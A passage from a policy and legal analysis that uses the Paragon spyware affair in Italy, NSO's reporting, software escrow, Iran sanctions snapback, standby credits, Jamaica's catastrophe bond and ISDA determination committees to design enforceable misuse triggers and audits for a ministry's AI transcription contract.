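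The best-documented example is Italy's purchase of Graphite, spyware made by Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded company now owned by US investors. The Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, COPASIR, described the terms in *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025). Italy's foreign intelligence agency signed a contract in December 2023 that bans the use of Graphite against journalists and human rights activists, and the domestic agency had similar terms.

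Graphite keeps two records on the agency's own premises. A database stores what operators took from each phone, and the agency can delete entries from it. An audit register lists every operation and every login, including Paragon's maintenance visits, and the agency cannot delete anything from it. Paragon told the committee that it doesn't know whom its customers target. An inspector would want to see this register, but it doesn't help Paragon if the agency won't let anyone read it.

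### From the alert to the search of the logs

On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor-in-chief of the Italian news site Fanpage. The Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* reports that Fanpage had sent an undercover reporter into the youth organisation of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. WhatsApp also warned Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who run a group that rescues migrants at sea.

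On 14 February Paragon and the two agencies agreed to stop using Graphite on new targets until COPASIR had investigated. The agreement apparently didn't cover people the agencies were already monitoring.

Paragon also offered to check the system logs for signs that someone had used Graphite against Cancellato, but the agencies refused. Intelligence sources quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* called the check "invasive, unverifiable in its scope, results and method". They said an inspection by a private foreign company would have exposed confidential data and damaged the agencies' reputation with other countries' services.

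Instead, COPASIR's members visited both agencies on 7 May and searched the database and the audit register for Cancellato's number themselves. They did not find it, and they found no request in the archives for permission to monitor him. In June the committee concluded that the agencies had not used Graphite against him.

The agencies had used the spyware against Casarini and Caccia. COPASIR found this lawful. Its report also repeats the explanation that the targeting didn't breach the contract, because the agencies had targeted the two men over possible links to irregular immigration and not as human rights activists. If that reading is right, an agency can get round the contract's ban on targeting activists by citing another reason. A drafter could prevent this by protecting listed people "whatever the reason for the targeting", with an exception for a court order that names them.

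### Two accounts of who ended the contracts

Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz on 9 June, four days after COPASIR's report came out, that it ended the contracts because Italy refused the check. The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit* notes that no spyware company had previously publicly acknowledged dropping a government customer over abuse.

The intelligence sources say that the break was mutual and that both sides signed a document on 12 April ending the relationship "without any further demands or obligations". COPASIR's report says only that after the suspension "the decision" was to end the contract anyway.

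The two accounts could both be true, since Paragon could have asked to end the contract and the agencies could have agreed. Each side had reasons to prefer its own version. Paragon advertises "ethical" spyware, and no intelligence agency wants people to think that its supplier dropped it. The important point for drafting contracts is that both sides agree Paragon asked for a check and Italy refused it.

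The terms of the exit document may have mattered more than who proposed it. If they released Italy from all further obligations, Paragon presumably gave up any right it had to check the logs later.

### A confirmed hack and an unknown customer

In June 2025, Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto laboratory that investigates spyware, had not yet found forensic confirmation that Cancellato's phone was infected. Its report *Graphite Caught* warned that Android phones often lose the relevant logs. The report did confirm that someone had targeted a second Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino, with Graphite.

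In March 2026, Italian prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato, Casarini and Caccia at the same time in late 2024, which suggested a single "infection campaign", as Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2026) reported in *Italian activists and journalist targeted by spyware in 2024, prosecutors confirm*. Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) quotes its researcher John Scott-Railton asking why earlier official investigations had not confirmed this.

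The prosecutors did not establish who ordered the hack. The timing points towards Italy, because the other two men were targeted in the same weeks and the Italian agencies admit to using Graphite on them. Meloni's government denies any involvement in hacking Cancellato. Paragon also has customers in many other countries, and COPASIR found nothing in Paragon's contracts or technology to stop them from targeting Italian numbers. A foreign agency could therefore have hacked him, although the timing would be quite a coincidence.

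COPASIR's search is evidence in the agencies' favour, but how strong it is depends on whether the register was complete. The committee relied on assurances that nobody could erase entries. Its members could have tested the search by looking up Casarini, whose number ought to have been there, but their report doesn't mention any such test. The report also gives May 2024 as the end of the operation against Casarini and 5 September 2024 as the date officials authorised Graphite for it, without explaining how both dates can be right.

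Paragon may be able to help investigators without opening Italy's logs. Citizen Lab says that each customer of a spyware company normally has its own servers and accounts. It traced the attacks on Pellegrino and another European journalist to a single customer, which it could not name, but Paragon might recognise the account. LaPresse's *Spyware, Paragon* (2025) reports that the company said in June 2025 it was ready to cooperate with investigations. But Wanted in Rome's *Paragon's Spyware Infected Phones in Italy* (2026) reports that Italian magistrates sent formal requests to the Israeli authorities and, more than a year later, had received no reply. Violante's *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (2026) found them still waiting in June 2026. Because the requests went through Israel, the lack of a reply may be partly the Israeli government's choice.

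Criminal courts elsewhere in Europe haven't done much better at identifying the customer. In February 2026, a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company that sold the spyware Predator. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, calls it the first conviction of its kind in Europe. But the sentences are suspended pending appeal, and nobody has identified who ordered the surveillance.

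### What NSO Group promises and reports

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, claims to have solved this problem by contract. It has said that it can't see whom its customers target, but that they must hand over their logs when it investigates and that it can suspend any customer who refuses. On paper, this is a stronger position than Paragon's in Italy, where the company could only ask for a check.

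NSO also publishes counts of its responses to misuse. Villpress' *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* gives these figures from NSO's reports.

| Period | Action that NSO reported |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2021 | Disconnected five customers for misuse, at a cost of $100 million, and dropped five more over wider human rights concerns |
| 2022 to 2023 | Suspended or terminated six customers, at a cost of $57 million |
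| 2024 | Opened three investigations, ended one contract and required corrective measures, such as human rights training, from another customer |

The sums suggest that NSO does sometimes cut off paying customers. But outsiders can't check the counts because NSO doesn't name the customers. The figures also don't separate customers who misused Pegasus from those who refused to open their logs. NSO's report on 2025 gives fewer details than earlier ones, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, which was published while the company was trying to re-enter the US market.

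Serbia is a good reason to doubt the procedure. In February 2025 Amnesty International found that someone had targeted two journalists in Serbia with Pegasus. The Record reported that this was Amnesty's third such finding about Serbian civil society in two years. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of the student protest movement. Outsiders can't tell whether NSO didn't investigate the earlier cases, whether it did and the customer kept the service or got it back, or whether more than one customer is targeting people in Serbia.

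Spyware vendors may also know more than they claim. NSO executives testified that customers played only a small part in installing Pegasus on the phones of 1,400 WhatsApp users, according to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*. In December 2026, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had access to data from Polish surveillance, which the company has long denied (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Amnesty International's *“Intellexa Leaks” investigation provides further evidence of spyware threats to human rights* (2025) found that Intellexa seems to have been able to read some customers' logs remotely, including the identities of targets.

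Either side can cite these cases. A vendor that can read the logs has little excuse for not noticing abuse, but the cases also make the Italian agencies' fear of having a foreign company in their systems look much less like a pretext.

### Making refusal the trigger

Neither Paragon nor Italy could prove to the other whether Italy had broken the contract unless Italy opened its logs. But everyone could see that Paragon had asked for a check and Italy had refused. The contract should therefore attach the consequence to the refusal. An arbitrator with no security clearance or knowledge of spyware can establish, for example, that the vendor sent a valid request on 3 March and that the ministry had not opened the logs by 10 March.

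A ministry that has misused the spyware has no reason to allow an inspection unless refusal ends the service as surely as proven misuse does. Under that rule, refusing gains it only secrecy about what it did. Some ministries will still choose secrecy, and the vendor will never learn the truth about them, but they will lose the service.

The vendor needs some way to cut off a customer's access. Sandvik (2026), in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*, quotes a Wired report that Paragon has no technical way to detect misuse or to disable a customer who commits it. However, Paragon says its system becomes ineffective in about 12 hours without essential updates. If so, it could presumably stop a customer by withholding updates. An AI vendor could use an expiring key in the same way for a model on the ministry's own machines, though it would take much longer to work.

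The vendor could abuse a trigger of this kind, and so could anyone able to send the vendor allegations. A hostile intelligence service might invent a victim every month to interrupt the ministry's work. So the contract should specify what evidence justifies a request, such as a warning from a phone company or a forensic report, and limit how many requests the vendor can make in a year.

### When the customer has good reason to refuse

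An *adverse inference* goes further than a refusal trigger. It treats the refusal as evidence that the ministry has something to hide. How good that evidence is depends on how often an innocent customer would refuse. Let *p* be the probability of misuse before the request, *a* the chance that a guilty customer refuses, and *b* the chance that an innocent one does. After a refusal, the probability of misuse is

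*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of misuse is 10% before any refusal and that guilty customers refuse inspection 90% of the time. If the customer is a bank and only 5% of innocent banks would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of misuse to 67%. If the customer is an intelligence agency and 80% of innocent agencies would refuse, a refusal raises it only to 11%.

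Italy's refusal is weak evidence that its agencies hacked Cancellato, because most intelligence services would probably have refused to let Paragon inspect their logs, whatever the logs contained. A tribunal that drew an adverse inference from every such refusal would mainly punish agencies for being secret.

The refusal trigger withstands this objection because the vendor only has to claim that the ministry broke its promise to open the logs. The trigger is still harsh if the only available inspector is a foreign company. The ministry would then have to give up either its secrets or its service, and it would lose more if it had better reasons for secrecy.

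A neutral inspector with a security clearance removes most of that difficulty. The ministry can no longer object that a foreign company is reading its files, so fewer innocent ministries would refuse. If *b*, the share of innocent ministries that refuse, fell from 80% to 10%, a refusal would raise the probability of misuse to 50%, enough to justify at least a suspension while someone investigates.

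COPASIR came fairly close to being such an inspector. Its members could enter the buildings and search the register, and they told the public what they found about one journalist without publishing anyone's files. The committee later said that it had known about Paragon's offer and had considered its own search equivalent. It probably wasn't quite equivalent, since Paragon's engineers would know better than legislators how someone could hide an entry. COPASIR is also part of the customer's state, and its report didn't mention the offer. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told The Record that the report's conclusions would be in question whether the committee hadn't known about the offer or had known and kept silent.

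COPASIR pointed out that Italian law requires the agencies to destroy intercepted material, which is hard if the software prevents deletion. The permanent register should therefore record who searched for whom and when, but not the messages.

For the interior ministry, the clause might read:

> If the Vendor receives a forensic report or a device maker's warning that a protected person was a target, it may ask [named inspector] to search the Ministry's logs, up to four times a year. The inspector must hold the clearance that the Ministry requires, must not work for the Ministry, the Vendor or either government, and may bring a cleared engineer. The inspector first tests the search on an entry known to exist, and tells both parties only "found", "not found" or "unable to tell". If the Ministry has not opened the logs within 7 days, the Vendor must suspend the service until the Ministry opens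 them. The suspension is not a finding of misuse. The Ministry must keep the audit register for three years after the contract ends, and the terms on requests, the inspector and results continue to apply for that period.

The fourth paragraph applies to "the service", not just to "new targets" as the Italian suspension did, but the emergency line would need its usual exemption. The fifth is there because of the document that the Italian agencies say both sides signed on 12 April. Under it, the ministry could still leave the contract, but the inspector could look up the journalist's number afterwards.

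## Escrow, guarantees and triggers that need little judgement

An arbitrator can tell from a few dated letters whether a ministry refused an inspection. Software buyers, banks and insurers also attach large consequences to facts a clerk could check. Working out who broke a contract can take years, and they need the code or the money sooner.

### What an escrow agent checks

An *escrow agent* is a neutral party that holds something of value and releases it when stated conditions occur. In software, the agent usually holds the *source code*, the version of a program that people can read, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A customer normally gets only the version that computers run, so they would struggle to maintain the program if the supplier went bankrupt.

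The papers of Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) include a typical agreement. It is a form from the escrow company Iron Mountain, attached to a contract for gaming software from IGT Global Solutions, and it works like this:

1. IGT gives Iron Mountain the source code and a written description of it. Iron Mountain compares the two by eye, and tests whether the code works only if someone pays for a test.
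2. The customer may request the code on four grounds. Three concern IGT's insolvency or its failure to carry on business. The fourth is a breach of the main contract that forces the customer to take over IGT's work.
3. Iron Mountain notifies IGT of the request within five business days.
4. IGT has 20 business days to send "contrary instructions", a signed statement on company letterhead that the ground has not occurred or that IGT has cured it.
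5. If no statement arrives, Iron Mountain releases the code. If one does, it keeps the code until the two sides agree, IGT withdraws the statement, or an arbitrator or court decides.

The fourth ground requires judgement, but Iron Mountain does not have to exercise it. It need not "inquire into the truth of, or evaluate the merit of" a notice that looks genuine. If IGT sent a false denial, Iron Mountain would still have to withhold the code. This limited role is presumably part of why the service is cheap, at $2,575 to set up and about $2,000 a year.

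The arbitrator decides whether IGT broke the contract, after briefs of at most ten pages and a hearing of at most two days. Under Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), written for software that the supplier hosts in the cloud, an arbitrator works from documents alone and decides only whether the supplier was in default when it sent its denial.

Under both agreements, a supplier can keep the code in escrow until arbitration ends by signing a one-page objection. SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000) has the same default after a 30-day wait. This is sensible for source code, because a supplier can't make its code secret again once a customer has read it. It would be a mistake in the interior ministry's contract, because if the vendor had to ask an agent to switch off transcription and the ministry could object, the ministry would object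 on the first day and keep transcribing during the arbitration.

### How sanctions on Iran came back without a vote for them

The UN Security Council adopted the opposite default in 2015, when it endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran. The Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes, and no veto from a permanent member, to impose sanctions, so Russia or China could have blocked new ones against Iran.

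The Council got around this with a procedure called *snapback* in Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). A state party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain and France could each veto that continued relief, while no member could use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

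Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes how Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. The three governments cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered Iran more time if it readmitted inspectors, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

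South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, proposed a resolution to continue the relief, as the procedure required, and then abstained in the vote. The resolution got four votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay got the same four votes on 26 September. The sanctions returned on 28 September and included an arms embargo, a ban on uranium enrichment and a global asset freeze, according to RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025).

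A letter to the UN Security Council, followed by 30 days without a successful vote to keep sanctions lifted, was enough to revive the sanctions on Iran. The Council never voted on whether Iran had broken the nuclear deal, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* describes it as acting "after determining" that Iran had.

China, Iran and Russia then called the notice "legally and procedurally flawed" in a joint letter published by the United Nations (2025). They said that the three European governments had no standing to invoke snapback because they had stopped keeping their side of the deal and had not exhausted its dispute procedure.

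They also had a precedent from 2020, when the United States claimed to trigger snapback and UN staff did not act on the claim because the Council was so divided over its validity. In 2025 the staff did give notice that the sanctions were returning, and a further letter published by the United Nations (2025) accused them of taking sides. The precedent is weaker than it looks, since the United States had withdrawn from the deal in 2018 and the Europeans had not. The complaint about the dispute procedure is harder to dismiss, because the resolution named nobody who could rule on a dispute quickly.

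A year later Russia and China still treated the sanctions as void. The sanctions had returned by default, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new vote to continue. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel, which 11 members supported, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the veto ended the mandate for independent monitoring.

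### A design for access keys that lapse

An AI contract could reverse the default in the same way. In this design, the separate access keys for each function lapse every month unless both parties renew them with an escrow agent:

> 1. The key for each function expires after 30 days. [Named agent] issues the next key only after receiving a signed renewal from each party.
> 2. The Ministry's renewal must certify that it has kept to the use limits, and [named official] must sign it.
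> 3. The Vendor must sign its renewal unless it sends the agent an objection naming the function, the limit and the Vendor's evidence. An objection in this form is valid whatever else the parties are disputing. The Vendor may object no more than twice a year.
> 4. If the Vendor objects, the agent appoints an arbitrator, who decides from documents alone, within 10 business days, whether the Vendor had reasonable grounds. The key stays expired until the arbitrator orders a new one.

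The escrow agent reads only two documents and doesn't listen to any recordings. An official who would quietly tolerate a listening programme may hesitate to sign a false statement about it every month, though the certificate wouldn't stop a determined ministry.

Without the third paragraph, the vendor could stop the service each month by not signing. The paragraph also borrows a rule from the Iran dispute: the ministry can't defeat an objection because the vendor was late with a software update. The fourth paragraph has the agent appoint the arbitrator, as Escrow London's template does, so that neither side can keep the post empty.

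The template is also the closest existing practice to this design. Under it, the agent holds the usernames, passwords and keys to the supplier's cloud accounts, but for the purpose of keeping the customer's service running. The arrangement depends on the supplier sending new credentials after every password change. If the supplier forgets, the agent can no longer get into the accounts. With an expiring key, a forgotten signature turns the service off instead. The agent should therefore send reminders, and a grace period of a few days would do little harm.

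### Banks that pay on documents

A *standby letter of credit* is a bank's promise to pay a *beneficiary* who presents specified documents. Suppose a customer worries that a builder will abandon the job. The builder's bank issues a standby credit for $1 million, payable on the customer's signed statement that the builder has defaulted. If the customer sends the statement, the bank checks it against the wording of the credit, pays, and recovers the money from the builder. *Demand guarantees* work much the same way.

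A bank decides whether to pay under a letter of credit by checking documents, without inspecting the goods or work. Flint (2019), in *Fraud, Letters of Credit, and the UCC*, cites a 1925 New York decision that a bank must pay if the documents match, even if it reasonably doubts the quality of the goods. English law is similar, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2017). The bank must honour a demand that complies with the terms, whatever the parties are disputing, with fraud as the main exception.

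In the United States the exception covers a forged or materially fraudulent document, and a payment that would help the beneficiary commit a material fraud, but not an ordinary breach of contract. Even when the exception applies, the statute, reproduced in the Illinois General Assembly's *Fraud and forgery*, requires the bank to pay certain innocent parties, such as a second bank that confirmed the credit and has already paid in good faith.

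The two can be hard to tell apart, and *A Comparative Analysis of the Standard of Fraud Required* quotes a description of fraud as an "inherently pliable concept". Kurkela (2008), in *Letters of Credit and Bank Guarantees Under International Trade Law*, says that a bank that suspects fraud generally needs a court decision or a temporary order as clear proof before it can refuse to pay. FindLaw's *Letter of Credit Litigation* explains that the bank may even oppose such an order, because its credits are worth less if traders doubt that it will pay.

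In practice, the credit changes who has to sue. Instead of the customer suing the builder and waiting for its money, the builder has to sue, either to block the payment to the customer or to get it back. The question of who broke the contract is the same, but the builder now bears the delay. ICC's *2005 LC Case Summaries* (2005) includes a Colorado case of this kind, in which a buyer, Lakeside at Pole Creek, sued to stop the beneficiary from drawing on a standby credit.

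### A design for a bond that the vendor can lose

A standby credit could give force to a vendor's duty to suspend. Since the ministry won't enforce that duty against itself, the bond would go to an outsider, such as the data protection authority. The vendor's bank would promise the authority $5 million, an arbitrary figure, on presentation of two documents:

- a signed statement from a named reviewer that a trigger fired on a given date
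- a log extract from the cloud company showing that the key for that function still worked 72 hours later

The bank would check signatures and dates. If the reviewer was wrong, the vendor could sue afterwards, but it would have paid by then. A vendor that earns $200,000 a month from the ministry's transcription would have a strong reason to stop on time.

The log extract is easy to check, but somebody still has to decide whether the trigger fired before signing the statement. The bank does not check that decision, so the signer must be independent. If the authority could sign the statement itself, it could collect $5 million even if the trigger had not fired, and the vendor would have to prove fraud to stop the payment. A panel that weighs evidence could sign instead, or the contract could replace the statement with a document that somebody else would produce anyway, such as a court judgment.

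A bond of this kind also makes the vendor too eager to stop, because it loses $5 million by stopping late but only some revenue by stopping over a rumour. The contract could reduce this bias by giving the ministry a second, smaller credit if the reviewer finds that the vendor suspended without grounds. The right size for each payment depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### What Jamaica's hurricane bond measured

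Some contracts pay out based on a measurement and require no statement about fault. Insurers call this a *parametric trigger*. In 2024 the World Bank issued a *catastrophe bond* for Jamaica. Investors put up $150 million, which they would lose if a strong enough hurricane hit the island.

The bond divided Jamaica and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at the storm's centre. (Lower pressure generally means stronger wind.) If a storm crossed a box at or below its threshold, investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money, on a sliding scale. The US National Hurricane Center supplied the pressure and the path, and a modelling company, AIR Worldwide, did the calculation (World Bank, 2025). This process didn't require anyone to assess the damage on the ground.

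Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid out in full if a hurricane's pressure was below 900 millibars in any of the bond's geographic boxes, according to Artemis' *Hurricane Melissa crosses Jamaica cat bond parametric boxes at 892mb*. Hurricane Melissa entered the boxes in October 2025 at 892 millibars. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) reports that, nine days after landfall, AIR Worldwide confirmed that Jamaica was due the full $150 million. In a dispute over the facts of a shutdown clause, the parties would probably still be exchanging letters after nine days.

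The drawback is that a damaging storm may not meet the trigger. Hurricane Beryl passed south of Jamaica in July 2024, and the prime minister declared the country a disaster area, but the bond paid nothing (Insurance Journal, 2025). Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that the bond would have released at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or the pressure reading had been 10 millibars lower. He puts the storm's cost to the government at $85 million to $200 million.

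The risk that the measurement doesn't match the real need is called *basis risk*. Critics thought Beryl was a clear case. The Bretton Woods Project (2024) quotes a report for the V20, a group of countries vulnerable to climate change, which called the conditions "hard and specific" and said they protected investors and left Jamaica exposed. In Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb 'Black Swan' Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025), someone who helped write the report was still sceptical after Melissa, saying it had taken a "black swan" to trigger the bond.

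Meenan disagrees. The designers intended the bond to cover losses expected about once in 42 years, but Beryl was roughly the fifth most costly storm in 25 years. Jamaica also had a contingency fund, regional insurance and a credit line for smaller disasters. Jamaica's Ministry of Finance and the Public Service (2024) said at the time that it had not designed every instrument to pay for every storm.

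Meenan is probably right about Beryl, but his argument depends on the other money being available. A shutdown clause with a single high threshold provides for no response below it. If a large jump in transcription is to stop the service, a smaller jump should at least lead to written questions or an inspection.

Lowering the threshold also makes a contract less attractive. A World Bank official told the Bretton Woods Project that bonds attract fewer investors if they pay out more often. A ministry would similarly want a discount, or a different vendor, if an ordinary busy month could trigger a shutdown of its service.

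### Designs for a stop on a named event

The ministry's contract could name events that an agent can confirm without investigating anyone. These are also designs, with invented numbers.

| Event | What the agent checks | What the trigger misses | How it could fire wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court rules the ministry's programme unlawful | A certified copy of the ruling | Secret programmes, and legal ones that the contract forbids | A higher court reverses the ruling a month later |
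| The annual audit certificate has not arrived by 1 March | Its own post | Misuse that the auditor overlooked | The auditor falls ill |
| Transcription exceeds 50,000 hours in 30 days | The cloud company's meter | A programme that stays at 49,000 hours | The ministry digitises its court archive |

The ministry would struggle to dispute any of these events, but a small and careful programme could avoid all three. The ruling would usually come years too late, since someone has to discover the programme before suing over it. The missed audit is probably the most useful of the three, because it works like the refusal trigger for spyware. It requires an auditor whom the ministry can't choose or dismiss.

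The volume trigger most resembles Jamaica's bond, except that the ministry can influence what is measured, while Jamaica cannot change the air pressure in a hurricane. The ministry knows the limit and can stay just below it or send the rest of its recordings to another vendor. A measurement is a worse guide to misuse once the measured party has a reason to manage it. Measuring several things at once, such as the hours of audio, the number of different speakers and the amount of storage, helps because a ministry would find it harder to keep them all low and still run a large programme.

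Someone independent should also take the meter reading, because the vendor and the ministry would both prefer a low number. If the trigger fired, the vendor would lose revenue and the ministry would lose the service. An outside firm with access to the billing records could play the role that AIR Worldwide played for the bond.

A sliding scale would make false alarms less harmful. At 50,000 hours the vendor could limit the ministry to its usual volume, and transcription would stop only at 100,000. Digitising the court archive would then take longer, which is annoying but does no lasting harm.

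### A design for keeping the emergency line on

An agent that only checks paperwork can't make an exception when people are in danger. If a key lapses during a flood because an official forgot to sign, the agent has no authority to issue another. The contract therefore has to list the tasks that will continue through any stop.

Ordinary escrow suits this well because customers already use it to keep a service running when the supplier fails. The escrow agent could hold a reserve key that works only for calls to the emergency number, up to a daily limit. It would release the key as soon as any other key lapsed or the vendor announced a suspension. The ministry wouldn't have to show that the stop was wrong, and the vendor would have no right to instruct the agent otherwise. The key could last 90 days, by which time the ministry should have found a replacement.

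The reserve key is useful only if it still gives access to a running model. If the stop is over misuse, the vendor can leave one running. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the agent would need a second copy of the model with another host, which most vendors would be reluctant to hand over. The key also needs testing. Iron Mountain sells a "full usability" test, in which its staff install and run the deposited software, because a deposit that looks complete may not work. The ministry and the vendor could run a similar test twice a year by switching the emergency line to the reserve key for an hour on a quiet night.

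## Independent experts and standing panels as judges

The contract needs a judge who works for neither side and who will listen to some of the ministry's recordings to decide whether they are court hearings or phone calls. An escrow agent can't decide this. The drafters have to settle five things about the judge before any dispute begins, because afterwards one side will usually gain from leaving them unsettled.

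- Who appoints and pays the judge? A ministry that must approve every name can prevent a ruling by approving none, so an outsider has to be able to fill an empty seat. If one side pays the whole fee, the other will suspect the judge of working for it.
- What evidence may the judge demand? A judge who sees only what the parties volunteer will see very little of the ministry's files.
- How fast must the judge rule?
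- Does the ruling bind at once, or only after every challenge has failed?
- Who may appeal, and on what grounds?

Bankers, builders and accountants have each answered these questions, in quite different ways.

### Bankers who rule on defaults

A *credit default swap* works roughly like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named company or government defaults. Until 2009 each buyer had to notify its own seller of a default. The seller could dispute the notice, and one dispute could hold up a whole chain of contracts. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the head of the New York Federal Reserve brought the biggest dealers and fund managers together to fix the system. According to the NZ Herald, their solution was to decide for themselves whether a default had occurred.

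Since then, five regional Determinations Committees have ruled for the whole market. *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review that the law firm Linklaters wrote for ISDA, the industry's trade association, describes how they work. Each committee has 15 voting seats, ten for dealers (broadly those that trade the most) and five for investment firms. In April 2024, most committees had only nine dealers and three investment firms. The dealers pay the running costs, although everyone who trades swaps benefits.

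Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), any party to a relevant swap can submit a question, and normally one voting member must agree to take it up. The members must vote by the second business day after their first meeting, unless 80% of them agree to wait. Finding that a default has occurred also requires 80%, which is 12 votes on a full committee. ISDA (2012) presented this threshold as a safeguard against either buyers or sellers of protection.

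If the committee's vote falls short, the question goes to three outside reviewers, typically retired judges, senior barristers or finance lawyers. ISDA's *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) excludes anyone a member firm employed in the three years before nomination. The committee can choose the reviewers unanimously. Otherwise it can strike names by an 80% vote, and the secretary draws from the rest at random. Each side files a brief of at most twenty double-spaced pages, and the reviewers normally decide within 12 business days of the referral. Their decision binds the market as a committee vote would.

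The committees decide quickly compared with courts. Linklaters counted 142 questions over five years. The committees answered about 20% of them within a week and 57% within 30 days, though a few took months. Only four questions had ever gone to outside reviewers.

The most public test came in early 2012, when Greece was pressing its creditors to exchange their bonds for new ones worth much less. On 1 March the European committee ruled unanimously that this had not yet triggered the credit default swaps, and many investors thought the ruling made the insurance worthless. Eight days later Greece used a new law to force the holdouts into the exchange, and the committee ruled unanimously that sellers of the swaps had to pay. Both rulings were defensible, because payment depended on whether Greece had bound unwilling creditors, not on whether it was in financial trouble.

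The members had to decide whether Novo Banco, a Portuguese lender, had suffered a "government intervention" of the kind that triggers a swap. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* reports that they failed to reach 80% agreement, so the question was due to go to the outside reviewers. The article raises the possibility that some people would say it should have gone to them from the start.

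Panel members might well vote in their own financial interest, because they often own the swaps they are ruling on. Linklaters quotes the law professor Dan Awrey's warning that dealers might "vote their book". ISDA's minimum standards keep traders away from the vote but allow the person who casts it to know what the firm stands to gain. The rules require every voting member to vote, even if it has a conflict of interest, unless it or an affiliate is the borrower in question. One regulator pointed out to Linklaters that the banks that rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, also had conflict policies.

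Linklaters found broad agreement that the committees usually reach the right result, although nine of the organisations it consulted sat on them. It still called the conflict of interest the greatest risk in the system and proposed adding three independent members, who could block a decision by voting together, except that on a committee of 15 the other 12 votes would be exactly the 80% needed to pass it. Simon Firth of Linklaters told an ISDA meeting that regulators were "very keen" on a completely independent committee, according to the trade publication IFR.

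The reforms have mostly changed who writes the rules, and firms with money at stake can still vote. Previously, only the committees could amend the rules, according to the law firm Ashurst, and one critic quoted in IFR's *CDS panel set to add independent committee* (2025) complained that the committee "marks its own homework". *Strengthening DC Governance* (O'Malia, 2025) announced that the committees had voted in July 2025 to create a separate governance committee. Under ISDA's (2025) proposed design, this body takes no part in deciding defaults and can't change rules in a way that could affect a live case. In June 2026 it helped select S&P Global to run the committees' administration, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA And The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee Select S&P Global* (2026).

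For the interior ministry's contract, the outside reviewers are a better model than the committee. Dealers on the committee trade thousands of swaps, so one that twists a definition today may lose by it next year, which gives it some reason to be fair. A ministry with only one contract at stake lacks that reason. Letting the ministry and the vendor strike names and then drawing the judge at random from the rest would suit both, since neither could choose the judge or keep the seat empty.

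### Builders who must obey first and argue later

A dispute over a tunnel can't wait for a court, because the contractor may run out of money halfway through the mountain. Large construction contracts therefore often name a *dispute board*, whose rulings the parties have to obey while they challenge them. The 2017 contract forms of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, work like this:

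1. The parties appoint one or three people at the start of the project and split their fees. If they can't agree on a name, an official whom the contract identifies makes the appointment.
2. The board visits the site regularly and reads the progress reports, so it knows the job before anyone quarrels.
3. Either party can refer a dispute. The board has 84 days to decide, unless both parties agree to a different period.
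4. Both parties must comply promptly, even if one of them objects.
5. A party that objects has 28 days to say so, or the decision becomes final. If it does object, either side can start an arbitration after a further 28 days, and the arbitrators can reopen everything.

British law sets a stricter time limit. Since the 1990s it has given the parties to most construction contracts a right to an adjudicator's decision within 28 days, or later if they agree, and courts enforce these decisions even when they look wrong.

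Most disputes seem to end with the board. The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes the boards, has long said that about 98% of the disputes referred to one go no further. That figure somewhat overstates how well the boards work. Companies that agree to have a board may be less quarrelsome than average, and some losers presumably give up because arbitration is expensive, not because they agree with the ruling. But even a much lower figure would be impressive for a process that takes three months.

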